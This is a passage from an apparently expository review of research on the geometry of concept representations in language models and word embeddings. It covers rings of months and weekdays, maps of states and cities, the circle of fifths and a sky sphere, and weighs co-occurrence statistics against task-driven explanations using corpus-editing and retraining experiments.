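For years, the first of the two leading waves is about one and a half times as large as the second. On a plot, the first year is at the lower left, the middle year at the top and the last year at the lower right, so the years form a horseshoe. For months, the two leading waves have equal size and complete exactly one turn. Faster waves add ripples in both cases.

A horseshoe-shaped curve can easily look like a ring. Engels and colleagues reported that the years of the twentieth century lie around a ring in GPT-2, and Modell and colleagues re-examined those vectors. They ranked the years by distance from 1900 along the curve, and the ranking matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99. If the curve had closed, 1999 would have been next to 1900 and the correlation would have been much lower.

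Modell and colleagues also suggest a computational reason for the ripples. A linear layer can compute a year's position from a gentle arc, but it needs a curve that bends through more dimensions to compute more complicated functions of the position. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the same bends are overtones of the pair counts. The ripples alone therefore don't favour either explanation.

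Irregularities in the curve may be more informative. The curve in Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings has kinks at the years of the two World Wars, which they attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about wartime events. Adding three years to 1940 is the same operation as adding three years to 1840, so we would have little reason to expect wartime kinks in a curve that came from year arithmetic, unless wartime dates also dominated the sums.

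But these kinks are in word embeddings, so they don't show what shaped a language model's representations of years. Kinks at the same dates in a language model would be better evidence. Gemma 2 2B isn't well suited to this test because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which makes its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other.

The word embeddings also show that a model can represent a year's numerical value without calculating with it. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020. The probes could predict the other years from a modest number of waves, and each additional wave improved the fit to the training years.

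Weekdays also seem to share part of their code with sequences that have no cycle. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn a word into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "A" into "B". In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers learned a way to split each word's vector into one part for its position in the sequence and another for the kind of sequence. Combining the position part of the Roman numeral "III" with the sequence part of "Monday" gave "Wednesday". So the model has a common code for "third" across sequences, in addition to whatever arranges the weekdays in a ring.

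Probes based on waves can't distinguish a ring from an open curve. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted such a probe to all but one word in a family and used it to identify the missing word. In each of six models, the probe identified six of the seven weekdays and eleven of the twelve months. It also identified typically five to eight of the words "one" to "ten", which don't wrap around.

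### States on a map

US states are arranged in two dimensions, and people don't add them. Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical table for the 48 contiguous states in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance on the map. The table's largest waves vary slowly across the country. The leading components of the states' representations in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B show similar patterns.

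The agreement is qualitative, and the researchers chose the two constants in the table by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Geography is still visible in the remaining components, and arithmetic with states could not have produced it.

### A theorem for other symmetries

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from cycles to arbitrary symmetry groups. A group here is a set of relabellings that includes every combination of its members and the reverse of each. If the group can turn any word in a family into any other, and none of its relabellings changes the co-occurrence table, their theorem gives the patterns that the word vectors can contain. The corpus then determines only how strong each pattern is.

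The reasoning extends the argument for circulant tables. Relabelling the words and then multiplying by the table gives the same result as multiplying first and relabelling afterwards. Relabelling an eigenvector therefore gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. So the eigenvectors can be grouped into sets that share an eigenvalue, and relabelling turns each eigenvector into a mixture of eigenvectors from the same set.

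A set that contains no smaller set of this kind corresponds to an irreducible representation, which assigns a matrix to each relabelling such that the matrices can't all be split into the same independent blocks. The words' coordinates are entries of these matrices, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. For the week, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines of the Fourier modes.

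Irreducible representations also give the number of components that should be equally strong. These components come in pairs for a cycle, and in sets of three, five, seven and so on when the statistics stay the same under every rotation of a sphere. The components for a sphere are the spherical harmonics, its equivalent of sines and cosines. The first three are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the others vary more rapidly across its surface.

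As with months, the proof covers only word embeddings.

### The circle of fifths

Musical chords have a larger symmetry group than months. There are 12 major and 12 minor triads (three-note chords). Transposition moves a chord up or down by some number of semitones. Inversion turns its intervals upside down, which swaps major and minor.

Storan and colleagues extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and tabulated how often each pair of triads occurred within three chords of each other. They averaged the counts for pairs that transposition and inversion make equivalent. This reduced the table to 19 independent numbers, which still accounted for 82% of its variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

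The theory predicts one ring of major triads and one of minor triads in the same plane. The predicted positions matched the word vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. On each ring, chords one semitone apart are separated by 150 degrees. Seven of these steps add up to 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords seven semitones apart are neighbours, as in the circle of fifths.

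The circle of fifths has frequency 5, whereas the circle of months has frequency 1. Transposition and month arithmetic are both addition modulo 12, which works equally well on either circle. The task symmetry therefore gives no reason for the two families to differ, but the pair counts do. Chords a fifth apart often follow each other in tonal music, and adjacent months often appear together in ordinary text. This comparison is probably the most informative one in the table about what determines the order of a ring.

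Storan and colleagues computed the Bach vectors directly from the chord counts, so the symmetry of the counts guarantees much of the result. They also found the same circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained to fill in missing chords, with a match of 0.91 to the predicted circle. However, they derived that prediction from ChordBERT's own vectors instead of from chord counts, and they chose a layer where the pattern was strong. The result shows that the network's geometry has the symmetry, but not that the chord counts produced it.

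### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 phrases, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They then fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on the celestial sphere, and tested it on objects left out of the fit. In six of the models, the predictions accounted for up to 65–85% of the variation in position, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

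Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations and found overtones as well as the sphere. In five of the seven models, the coordinates of the globe came first and the overtones followed in roughly the predicted order. They present this as evidence that the sphere comes from the statistics of text.

The text itself gives weaker support. In Storan and colleagues' Wikipedia extract, how often two objects appeared together was almost uncorrelated with how close they are in the sky (a correlation of 0.01). They attribute this to other uses of the same names. They then screened 24 old astronomy books and kept the four whose pair counts correlated significantly with the objects' positions. At their threshold, about one of the 24 books would pass by chance.

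The four books contain 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse. The objects' pair counts gave a rough sphere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Mistral Large 2 scored 0.92. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind was enough to match that score, and a large model could well have been trained on that much.

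The books show that some writing contains the pattern. But the researchers selected the books for that pattern, so they don't show that it remains detectable in a full training corpus, where other uses of the names could obscure it. The language models may avoid this problem by using context. With generic prompts, such as "X is composed mainly of", the sphere almost vanished from the leading components. A theorem about one fixed vector per word can't explain that dependence on the prompt.

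It is also unclear what the sphere is for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked gpt-oss-120b for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, even though it had the weakest sphere of the models.

Questions about stars can have task symmetry even though people don't add stars. If we rotated the whole sky, the answer to "Which constellation is closest to Vega?" would rotate with it. Questions about neighbouring states are similar. But these questions relate only two names, so each correct answer in the training text also adds to the count of how often those names appear together, and learning the task is almost the same as learning co-occurrence. Stars and states have no rule that needs three words, like the one that connects "two", "Monday" and "Wednesday".

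### Other differences between the concepts

All these comparisons are observational, and the families differ in many ways besides their symmetries, any of which could affect the geometry. In the Wikipedia extract, each month appears about 3,000 times, while Storan and colleagues counted about 800 mentions of celestial objects in total. Some terms are also more ambiguous than others. Only 16% of the occurrences of "may" passed their filter for the month, and the letter "A" is also an article. Tokenisation visibly affected Gemma's vectors for both years and states.

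The models and methods also differ. The colours come from a text embedding model, the years from GPT-2, Gemma and word embeddings, and the stars from much larger language models. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics have a clear symmetry. That is reasonable for testing the theorem, but it leaves out families with a regular geometry and irregular pair counts, which could be the strongest evidence against the data explanation.

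We also can't treat rare arithmetic as absent. Web designers, for example, write code that rotates hues by a number of degrees. If such code made up one token in a billion, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain 10,000 tokens of it. That may be too little to shape how a model represents colours, but we don't know how much is enough.

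## What happens when a corpus's cyclic statistics are broken?

Months, colours and stars differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause. Editing the statistics of a single family avoids that problem, because the words stay the same and only the words they appear with change. If cyclic co-occurrence produces the circle of months, destroying the cyclic pattern should destroy the circle. Researchers have tried this on a table of word counts for the names of the months, and for numbers they have gone further and retrained language models.

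### Deleting the pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues started from their Wikipedia co-occurrence table, which has 25,000 rows and columns. For every pair of months i and j, they replaced the measured joint frequency with P(i)P(j), the value expected by chance. This set all 144 entries in the months' block of M to zero, which removed the block's information about which months are close together. They left the rest of the table unchanged and computed new 1,000-dimensional word vectors.

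The months still formed a ring in calendar order. (As before, the researchers left out "May" when computing the axes.) The inner products among the new month vectors were close to the co-occurrence values the researchers had deleted, so the calculation had roughly restored the missing block from the rest of the table.

The paper's abstract describes the edit as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited the table instead. Deleting a sentence about skiing in December and January would also delete the links between "skiing" and both months. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would make different months co-occur less often than chance. If no pairs of different months were left, their entries in M would be −2, the lowest possible value, instead of zero. Editing the table was therefore more precise. The experiment involved no language model, so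 the result applies only to word embeddings.

For word embeddings, the result removes a doubt about the earlier evidence, that date arithmetic in Wikipedia might have supplied some of the cyclic pattern in the counts for pairs of months. A sentence such as "two months after March is May" affects the table of counts mainly through the pair March and May. The edit erased the counts for every pair of months, so the circle that survived can't have come from them.

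### How other words restore the circle

This is because the time of year influences many words besides the names of the twelve months. Even without any direct link between December and January, we could tell they are close because both often appear near words such as "ski".

The embedding has to use this information because its dimensions are limited. With 25,000 dimensions, it could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. With 1,000, it can keep only the patterns that account for most of the table, so it keeps the seasonal pattern shared by many words and loses the block of 144 zeros that contradicts it.

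Karkada and colleagues make this precise by modelling the time of year as a hidden variable. If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalues of their co-occurrence table and the gaps between eigenvalues of different frequencies grow in proportion to N. Deleting the month pairs changes 144 entries however large N is. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn to roughly the size of the change in the table divided by the gap between eigenvalues, so the limit shrinks towards zero as N grows.

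A small calculation gives an idea of how many words this takes. Suppose the association between two words is proportional to the cosine of the angle between their times of year. There are twelve months and h other seasonal words, both spread evenly over the year, and the embedding keeps only the two strongest dimensions. Erasing the month pairs then multiplies the radius of the month circle by

√(λ / (λ + 24)), where λ = (h + √(h² + 48h)) / 2

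| Other seasonal words (h) | Radius of the month circle after the deletion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of the original |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With no other seasonal words, the circle disappears, as expected. Ten such words are enough to keep almost two thirds of its radius, with every month in the right place. The strength of the association cancels out of these percentages. Real counts are noisier, and real seasonal words aren't spread evenly over the year.

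Karkada and colleagues tried the same thing with real counts. They cut the table down to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, kept the month pairs at zero, and computed vectors from what was left. The months again formed a ring, this time with "May" included. When they replaced the seasonal words with the seventeen words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. Extra words therefore help only if they vary with the season. This failure also makes it less likely that date sums contributed indirectly to the surviving circle, because the remaining traces of a date sum in the table are mostly pairs of a month and a number word.

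For a larger test, the researchers scored every word in the vocabulary by how seasonal it is. If A(w, m) is the affinity between word w and month m, computed from their vectors, the score is

|Σ A(w, m) exp(2πi m/12)|, summed over the twelve months

A word with the same affinity to every month scores zero, because the twelve terms cancel. A word tied to one part of the year gets a high score, and the angle of the complex number inside the bars indicates which part. The 100 highest-scoring words gave a very accurate reconstruction of the month block. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of these words used, so halving it takes four times as many words. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate, which fits the idea that each word gives a rough indication of where a month belongs in the year.

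The researchers chose these words for their relation to the months, so it's no surprise that they reduced the error. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary are a fairer test, and they also reduced the error, though more slowly. This suggests that weak seasonal information is spread through much of ordinary vocabulary.

Season is only one of many patterns in a real co-occurrence table, so Karkada and colleagues extended the model to words that also differ in yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural. If season and the other attributes affect co-occurrence independently, each has its own eigenvectors, and the circle keeps its shape. However, an embedding with very few dimensions keeps the seasonal pattern only if that pattern's eigenvalues are among the largest.

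Places seem to have helper words as well. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports how a common word's similarity to place names correlates with the places' latitude and longitude. The correlations were as high as 0.45 for individual words, although none of these words states a coordinate.

### Removing pairs from real text

Regularities in word embeddings have also persisted after edits to the text itself, though for other kinds of words. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, studied analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany". A word embedding can often complete these by taking the vector for France, subtracting the one for Paris, adding the one for Berlin and finding the nearest word.

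For each relation, such as a country and its capital, they deleted every sentence containing a matching pair from a 3-billion-token corpus of web text and retrained word2vec from scratch. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, which is the closest counterpart to removing all sentences that mention two months.

Average accuracy over six relations in one standard test set fell from 51.9% to 43.7% after the first edit and to 41.2% after the stricter one. To check that the loss wasn't just due to having fewer examples of each word, Chiang and colleagues also replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. The average was 43.9%, almost the same as after the first edit. They call the degradation marginal, which is fair for most relations, but accuracy on capitals around the world fell from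 49.4% to 31.3%, a drop of more than a third.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) treats this persistence as one of the facts that a theory of word embeddings must explain. The paper's explanation is that a few strong patterns dominate the table. Karkada and colleagues applied this explanation to the months.

The same problem would affect an experiment on a language model. If researchers removed every sentence that names two months from the model's training text and the circle remained, the months' co-occurrence with seasonal words could still explain it.

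The ring of weekdays might depend more on the weekdays' own pairs than the ring of months depends on pairs of months. Words such as "office" and "church" help to separate working days from the weekend, but few words distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday. Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion only on months, so this remains a guess.

### Retraining language models on numbers

Fu and colleagues did retrain language models, and they studied numbers. These are the models of about 300 million parameters described earlier, each trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokeniser gives every whole number from 0 to 999 a single token, so each number has its own embedding. The researchers tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit.

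They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing. With T equally common classes,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

and the researchers multiply this by 100. The table gives kappa for the last digit in each training condition, together with the accuracy it corresponds to.

| Training condition | What the model loses | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 85.4 | 87% |
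| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2 | 79% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0 | 58% |
| 1 number per segment | All interaction between numbers | 45.0 | 51% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 | 75% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7 | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | All but the closest words | 47.3 | 53% |
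| Windows of 2 tokens | Everything except the previous token | 40.3 | 46% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | The link between a number and its surrounding words | 28.8 | 36% |
| Each number resampled independently | Everything except how common each number is | About 0 | About 10% |

Only the last two conditions change the text. To limit the numbers per segment, the researchers changed the attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens the model can use. They divided each sequence into segments, with boundaries halfway between numbers, and blocked attention across the boundaries. The windows work similarly but have a fixed length.

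The surrounding words are very important. In the swapped condition, each text received a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. This kept sequences such as "1, 2, 3" intact but separated them from the words that had originally surrounded them, and kappa fell by about two thirds. In the condition with one number per segment, the model could learn only from the surrounding words and still scored 45.0.

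We can't tell from these results how much of the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 comes from the loss of sums. A model that never sees two numbers together can't learn to add them, but it also can't learn from page ranges, lists, scores or pairs of dates. The mask also shortens the context, and shortening it to 64 tokens alone lowered kappa by 13 points.

The results from Fu and colleagues do show that a language model can learn more from text than simple pair counts would suggest. They also tested two methods based on pair counts, on the same 10 billion tokens. Word2vec scored 29.3, and a method that uses a table of positive associations between words scored 27.1. The transformer trained with one number per segment did better than both, even though no segment could contain a sum. So if a language model has structure that pair counts can't explain, the cause isn't necessarily arithmetic and could be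 patterns among several ordinary words.

Changing the optimiser affected the score about as much as some of the edits did. The unedited transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. All the conditions in the table used Muon, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it would be risky to compare edited corpora across studies that used different optimisers.

### A Fourier spike is not enough

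Fu and colleagues also measured periodic structure in another way, and here the edits had almost no effect. They applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings in counting order. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n and there are N numbers, the component at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

and its squared length is the power at that frequency. A spike at period 10 means that the power at ν = 1/10 is higher than at neighbouring frequencies. The transformer trained on unedited text had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did the models in every other condition, including the one with independently resampled numbers, where the probe for the last digit was at chance.

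Resampling preserves only how often each number appears, so these frequencies alone must be enough to produce the spikes. Transforming the list of frequencies directly, without a model, confirmed this by producing spikes at the same periods. People presumably write round numbers such as 20 and 50 more often than 21 and 53, which creates a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues' theorem explains how spikes can exist when a linear probe fails. Sort the numbers into T groups by their remainder, which for T = 10 means by last digit. The total power at period T and its overtones then satisfies

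total power = N × (average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average)

Power at this period therefore means that the groups have different averages. It does not measure how widely the numbers are scattered around those averages.

The first part of the theorem, that no linear probe can do better than chance if the power is zero, is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, −1, 0 and 1. The even numbers average 0 and so do the odd ones, so there is no power at period 2. But a probe that calls everything above 0.5 odd and everything else even is right for three of the four. Some power at the period is still necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder perfectly, because groups that a probe separates completely must have different averages.

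The second part is that no amount of power is sufficient. The proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

Fu and colleagues give an example with T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, the number 7 sits at 35 and 997 at 37.97. The other numbers ending in 7 lie between them, and the numbers ending in 8 start at 40. Nine cuts along the line are enough to separate the numbers by last digit.

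If B is instead 21, the number 27 sits at 77, between 32 at 73 and 33 at 78. A linear classifier can assign only one continuous stretch of the line to each digit, and any long stretch now contains all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so accuracy falls to about 10%. The power at period 10 and its overtones stays exactly the same, because B raises the average of every group by the same amount.

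The formal proof uses B larger than 45, so that each block of ten numbers ends before the next begins. At B = 50 the position of n is 5n, an ordinary number line. This version has the same power at period 10 as the other two, but no peak there, because the neighbouring frequencies are just as strong. The proof is therefore about power, and examples like B = 21 are needed to show that a visible spike can mislead too.

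Fu and colleagues found something similar in a trained 12-layer LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text in order and carries a memory from one token to the next. Trained on the same text as the transformer, the LSTM had more power at period 10, yet the probe stayed near chance for every remainder they tested. They also grouped the number embeddings by last digit and measured the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them, along the direction that made this ratio largest. The ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, so its number embeddings probably record little more than how common each number is.

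A four-layer version behaved the same way, so the number of layers is unlikely to be the cause. Two other recurrent architectures, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, had readable last digits, with kappa above 69 under both optimisers.

### Measuring whether a circle has gone

An experiment that edits a corpus of date words needs a test for whether the circle remains. The number experiments suggest checking spectral structure and linear readability separately. Fu and colleagues suggest testing whether weekdays and months can also have one without the other. Their methods need some changes first because there are so few weekday and month names.

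Even random vectors would have some Fourier power at frequency 1, the frequency of the calendar circle. The share measured for the twelve average month vectors therefore has to be compared with a baseline. Once the average is subtracted, twelve vectors have eleven independent patterns of variation, and the calendar circle accounts for two of them. By chance, it would receive 2/11 of the variance on average, or 18%. For weekdays the figure is 2/6, or 33%. A single unusual month can produce the same share without any circle. If eleven months had identical vectors and only "May" differed, frequency 1 would receive exactly 2/11 of the variance.

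Linear probes have the opposite weakness, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe on average month vectors can fit almost any arrangement of the months. Fu and colleagues had 1,000 numbers, so they could fit a probe to some and test it on others with the same last digits. Months don't allow a comparable test, since each month has only one average vector.

One solution is to use the month or weekday in many different sentences. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They fitted the weekday plane to a third of the excerpts and examined the rest. They also replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. Changing the context moved all seven activations together without rotating them around the ring. It therefore makes sense to compare the seven days within each context and subtract their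 average, because variation between contexts might otherwise hide a circle.

Reading the day correctly doesn't establish a circle either, because seven days on seven perpendicular axes would be just as easy to tell apart. The order of the points is better evidence, if the method doesn't assume the calendar order. The shortest closed route through the points meets this condition because it depends only on the distances between them. A random arrangement would give the calendar order once in 360 times for weekdays and about once in 20 million for months.

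Checking the order of the months can't show that their circle has weakened, though. In the calculation with ten seasonal words, the edit shrank the circle's radius by over a third but left the months in perfect order. An experiment therefore also has to measure the circle's size relative to the other variation in the vectors.

### What these edits leave untested

Neither set of experiments separates date arithmetic from the seasonal statistics by removing one and keeping the other. Karkada and colleagues erased one source of cyclic co-occurrence but left another in place, and they used a kind of model that can't learn date arithmetic. Fu and colleagues used models that can learn arithmetic, but they studied numbers instead of dates, and their edits removed many other patterns along with sums.

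No one seems to have retrained a language model on text with shuffled or filtered calendar words. The closest later work, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), describes further training of an existing model, using a small set of added weights, on the month problems of Feucht and colleagues with sums of at most 24. This training sharpened the number circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 that the model already used for ordinary addition. But the model had learned its month vectors from ordinary text beforehand, so the experiment can't show where the circle of months came from.

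Adapting the attention mask of Fu and colleagues could test whether a circle needs date arithmetic to form. If every segment contained at most one month, counting abbreviations and numerical dates, a model could never learn that two months after March is May, because March and May would never appear together. "Ski" would still appear near "December". A circle that formed under these conditions could not have come from date arithmetic that starts and ends with a month. If no circle formed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the mask also separates months that appear together outside arithmetic and shortens the context.

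The reverse experiment would have to break the links between the months and much of the vocabulary. It could do this by replacing each month name outside date sums with a randomly chosen one, much as Fu and colleagues resampled numbers. The sums would be hard to find, though. "The trial began in March and ended two months later, in May" contains one, and so do many sentences that never mention an offset next to a month.

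## What happens when the facts stay fixed and the task changes?

Researchers write every line of a synthetic corpus, so they don't have to search for the sums. They can also keep the facts fixed and change only the kind of problem in the text. If the model's internal geometry then changes, the facts alone can't have determined the geometry.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept a map of cities fixed and changed the task. A map has no cycle, so the results can't show where the circle of months comes from. But they test a more general idea behind the task explanation, that what a model has to compute affects how it arranges its representations of the words involved.

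### Seven tasks on one map

Park placed 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants, on a flat map and gave each one a random identifier between 0 and 9999. The training lines looked like this:

dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769

In this task, the model must output the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. Park wrote a million lines for each of seven tasks, none containing coordinates, and trained small transformers with six layers and 128-dimensional hidden states to predict every character.

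| Task | Answer | Geometry when trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Threads |
| Area of a triangle of three cities | Number | Arcs |
| Angle formed by three cities | Number | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter of a shape with cities as corners | Number | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass direction between two cities | One of eight directions | Separate clusters |
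| Whether a city lies inside the outline of several others | True or false | Diffuse cloud |
| Whether two lines between cities cross | True or false | None, because training failed |

These descriptions come from PCA plots, and the broad types recurred across three random seeds. Linear probes showed less difference between tasks. For each of the six tasks that a model could learn when trained on that task alone, a probe eventually read the cities' coordinates with an R² close to 1.

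*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a companion paper on the same experiments, explains how both results can be true. The models contain a linear map of the world even after training on one task, but other variation can hide it in a PCA plot. Training on more tasks enlarges the map until it dominates, and in a model trained on all seven, PCA alone shows a recognisable map. So the task mostly affected how prominent the map was and what else the vectors contained.

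The same could happen with months. Co-occurrence might produce a faint ring that date arithmetic then enlarges. A researcher who relied on PCA plots would wrongly attribute the whole ring to arithmetic.

The geometry also formed early, within roughly the first 15% of training, and then hardly changed while accuracy kept rising. A task can therefore shape a model's vectors well before the model is good at the task, which is one more reason not to conclude much from GPT-2's failure at date problems.

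### How similar are the geometries?

To compare models, Park used centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, we subtract the average from the cities' vectors and put the inner product of every pair in a table. If K and L are the tables from two models, then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of cities. The score is 1 when the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their rotation or overall size, and 0 when the tables have nothing in common.

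For the weekdays, the calendar circle and the circle at frequency 2 have a CKA of exactly 0, although both are perfect circles and addition works on both. Seven days at equal distances from one another have no cyclic order, but they still score 0.58 against the calendar circle. This baseline is much lower for Park's cities because their vectors have 256 entries. If the cities varied equally in all 256 directions, they would score about 0.09 against a flat map.

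At layer 5, similarity scores between models trained on different single tasks fell as low as 0.48, and models trained on the distance task resembled the others least. Even models trained on the same task differed substantially when they started from different random seeds, so one run per task would not be enough to show that a shape came from the task. When each model was trained on two tasks, every comparison scored above 0.84. Park also averaged the scores over only those pairs of models with no task in common. This average rose to about 0.85 with two tasks per model and stayed there with three, except in layer 3, where it was still rising.

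Park interprets this as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which says that the more tasks a representation has to support, the fewer representations will work. Park argues that the variety of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence, since the single-task models also performed well. But the comparison doesn't fully separate task variety from the amount of distinct data. Every model read 42 million lines, but a single-task model saw one million different lines 42 times each, while a two-task model saw two million 21 times each. A single-task model trained on two million different lines would be a fairer comparison.

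The crossing task complicates the idea that each task produces its own geometry. A model trained only on crossing stayed near chance and formed no readable map, but the model learned crossing when Park added any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task supplies coordinates that crossing can use. If date arithmetic worked this way in language models, co-occurrence would produce the ring first and arithmetic would depend on it. Small networks that learn modular addition from scratch show that arithmetic doesn't always need an existing ring.

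### Adding cities to a finished map

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task model on 100,000 lines that included them, mixed with some of the original data. After training on lines from the angle task, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant degree, but after training on lines from the distance task, it could use them only for distances.

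In further runs that trained on two tasks, adding the distance task often gave worse results than training on the other task alone. A probe fitted to the existing cities also placed Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large as in runs without distance. A model trained on the new cities from the start placed them as well as any others, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem.

These runs all started from the same model and added the same cities, so the facts and the existing map were identical. Whether a new name joined the map depended on the lines that introduced it. A task also tended to transfer better to tasks whose single-task geometry resembled its own, but Park presents this as a correlation and doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

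### The text changed as well

Park's experiments hold the facts fixed, but each task produces different text, which can affect the geometry. Distances are numerals, compass directions are letters, and a line may contain two cities or many. Cities whose identifiers began with 0 formed separate clusters unrelated to their locations, and Park left those cities out of the analysis. His explanation is that numerical answers never begin with 0, so the model learns to treat a leading zero differently.

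Under the data explanation, the first thing to check is how often cities appear together, which depends on how Park chose them. He describes drawing groups of cities from the map, but specifies uniform sampling only for the model that included Atlantis from the start. He doesn't say whether he balanced the answers. Balancing could matter for the true-or-false tasks, because selecting lines by their answer would make some combinations of cities more common than others. The code is public, so other researchers can check.

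The million distance lines include fewer than 8% of the roughly 12.9 million possible pairs of cities. If the pairs were sampled uniformly and independently of the answers, nearby cities appear together no more often than distant ones. The choice of pairs then gives no information about the map, yet the model still learns it.

But pairs of a city and an answer contain information about location. A city at the western edge of the map lies west of almost every other city, so when it appears in a given position in the question, the answers mostly point the same way, while a city in the middle gets a more even mix. The answers can therefore help place the cities, much as "ski" and "beach" helped place the months after Karkada and colleagues had erased the pairs of months. City-direction pairs would have given similar clues to the small network described earlier that learned directions between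 American cities.

This happens because a map has edges. If seven towns lie along a straight road, one kilometre apart, a town at the end is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilometres from the others, while the middle town is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 kilometres from them. The answer "6" therefore appears only with the two end towns. If the road forms a ring instead, the distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for every town, so knowing one town doesn't help predict the answer.

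Park's results therefore show that facts alone don't determine the geometry. They don't show how much of the difference between tasks comes from the calculations and how much from the pairs of cities and answers.

### The same images with different targets

Supervised learning separates inputs from targets more cleanly, because a researcher can train two networks on the same inputs but different targets. Every statistic of the inputs then stays the same.

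In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) kept the images fixed and changed the task, using three standard image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained one network to name the class of each image and another to reconstruct its pixels. Both networks used the same design for the encoder, the part that turns an image into an internal vector, but their remaining layers differed to suit the output.

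In the classifier, images of the same class formed compact clusters. The reconstruction network had no such clear organisation, apart from modest grouping among the digits and the clothing. Pandolfo and colleagues conclude that the task shapes the geometry. The inputs seem to affect it too, since the classifier also grouped the animals together and the vehicles together, although the labels did not specify these groups. Similarities between the images probably account for this.

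The evidence consists of plots made with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The plots place all the images along a single line, so they can show clusters but not a ring. Pandolfo and colleagues give no numerical measure of the difference. The labels also provide information that the images alone do not.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) describes another supervised experiment, in which the task and the input statistics compete more explicitly. A network received eight random numbers per example. The signs of the first two determined the correct class, and the only correlations were among the other six. Training made the network's internal representation most sensitive to the first two. A representation shaped only by correlations in the inputs would have been more likely to emphasise the other six.

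Theory can predict the geometry more exactly when there are several tasks on the same inputs. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-Task Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that assign several labels to each input. Each task has a weight vector for scoring each of its labels. Wang and colleagues found that the shared representation of an input approaches a scaled sum of the weight vectors for its correct labels.

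Suppose a network has to identify the day and also whether it falls on a weekend. Saturday's representation would be a "Saturday" vector plus a "weekend" vector, and Sunday's would contain the same "weekend" vector. The weekend task would tend to bring the two representations closer together, even though the inputs hadn't changed.

### Changing the prompt is not changing the training

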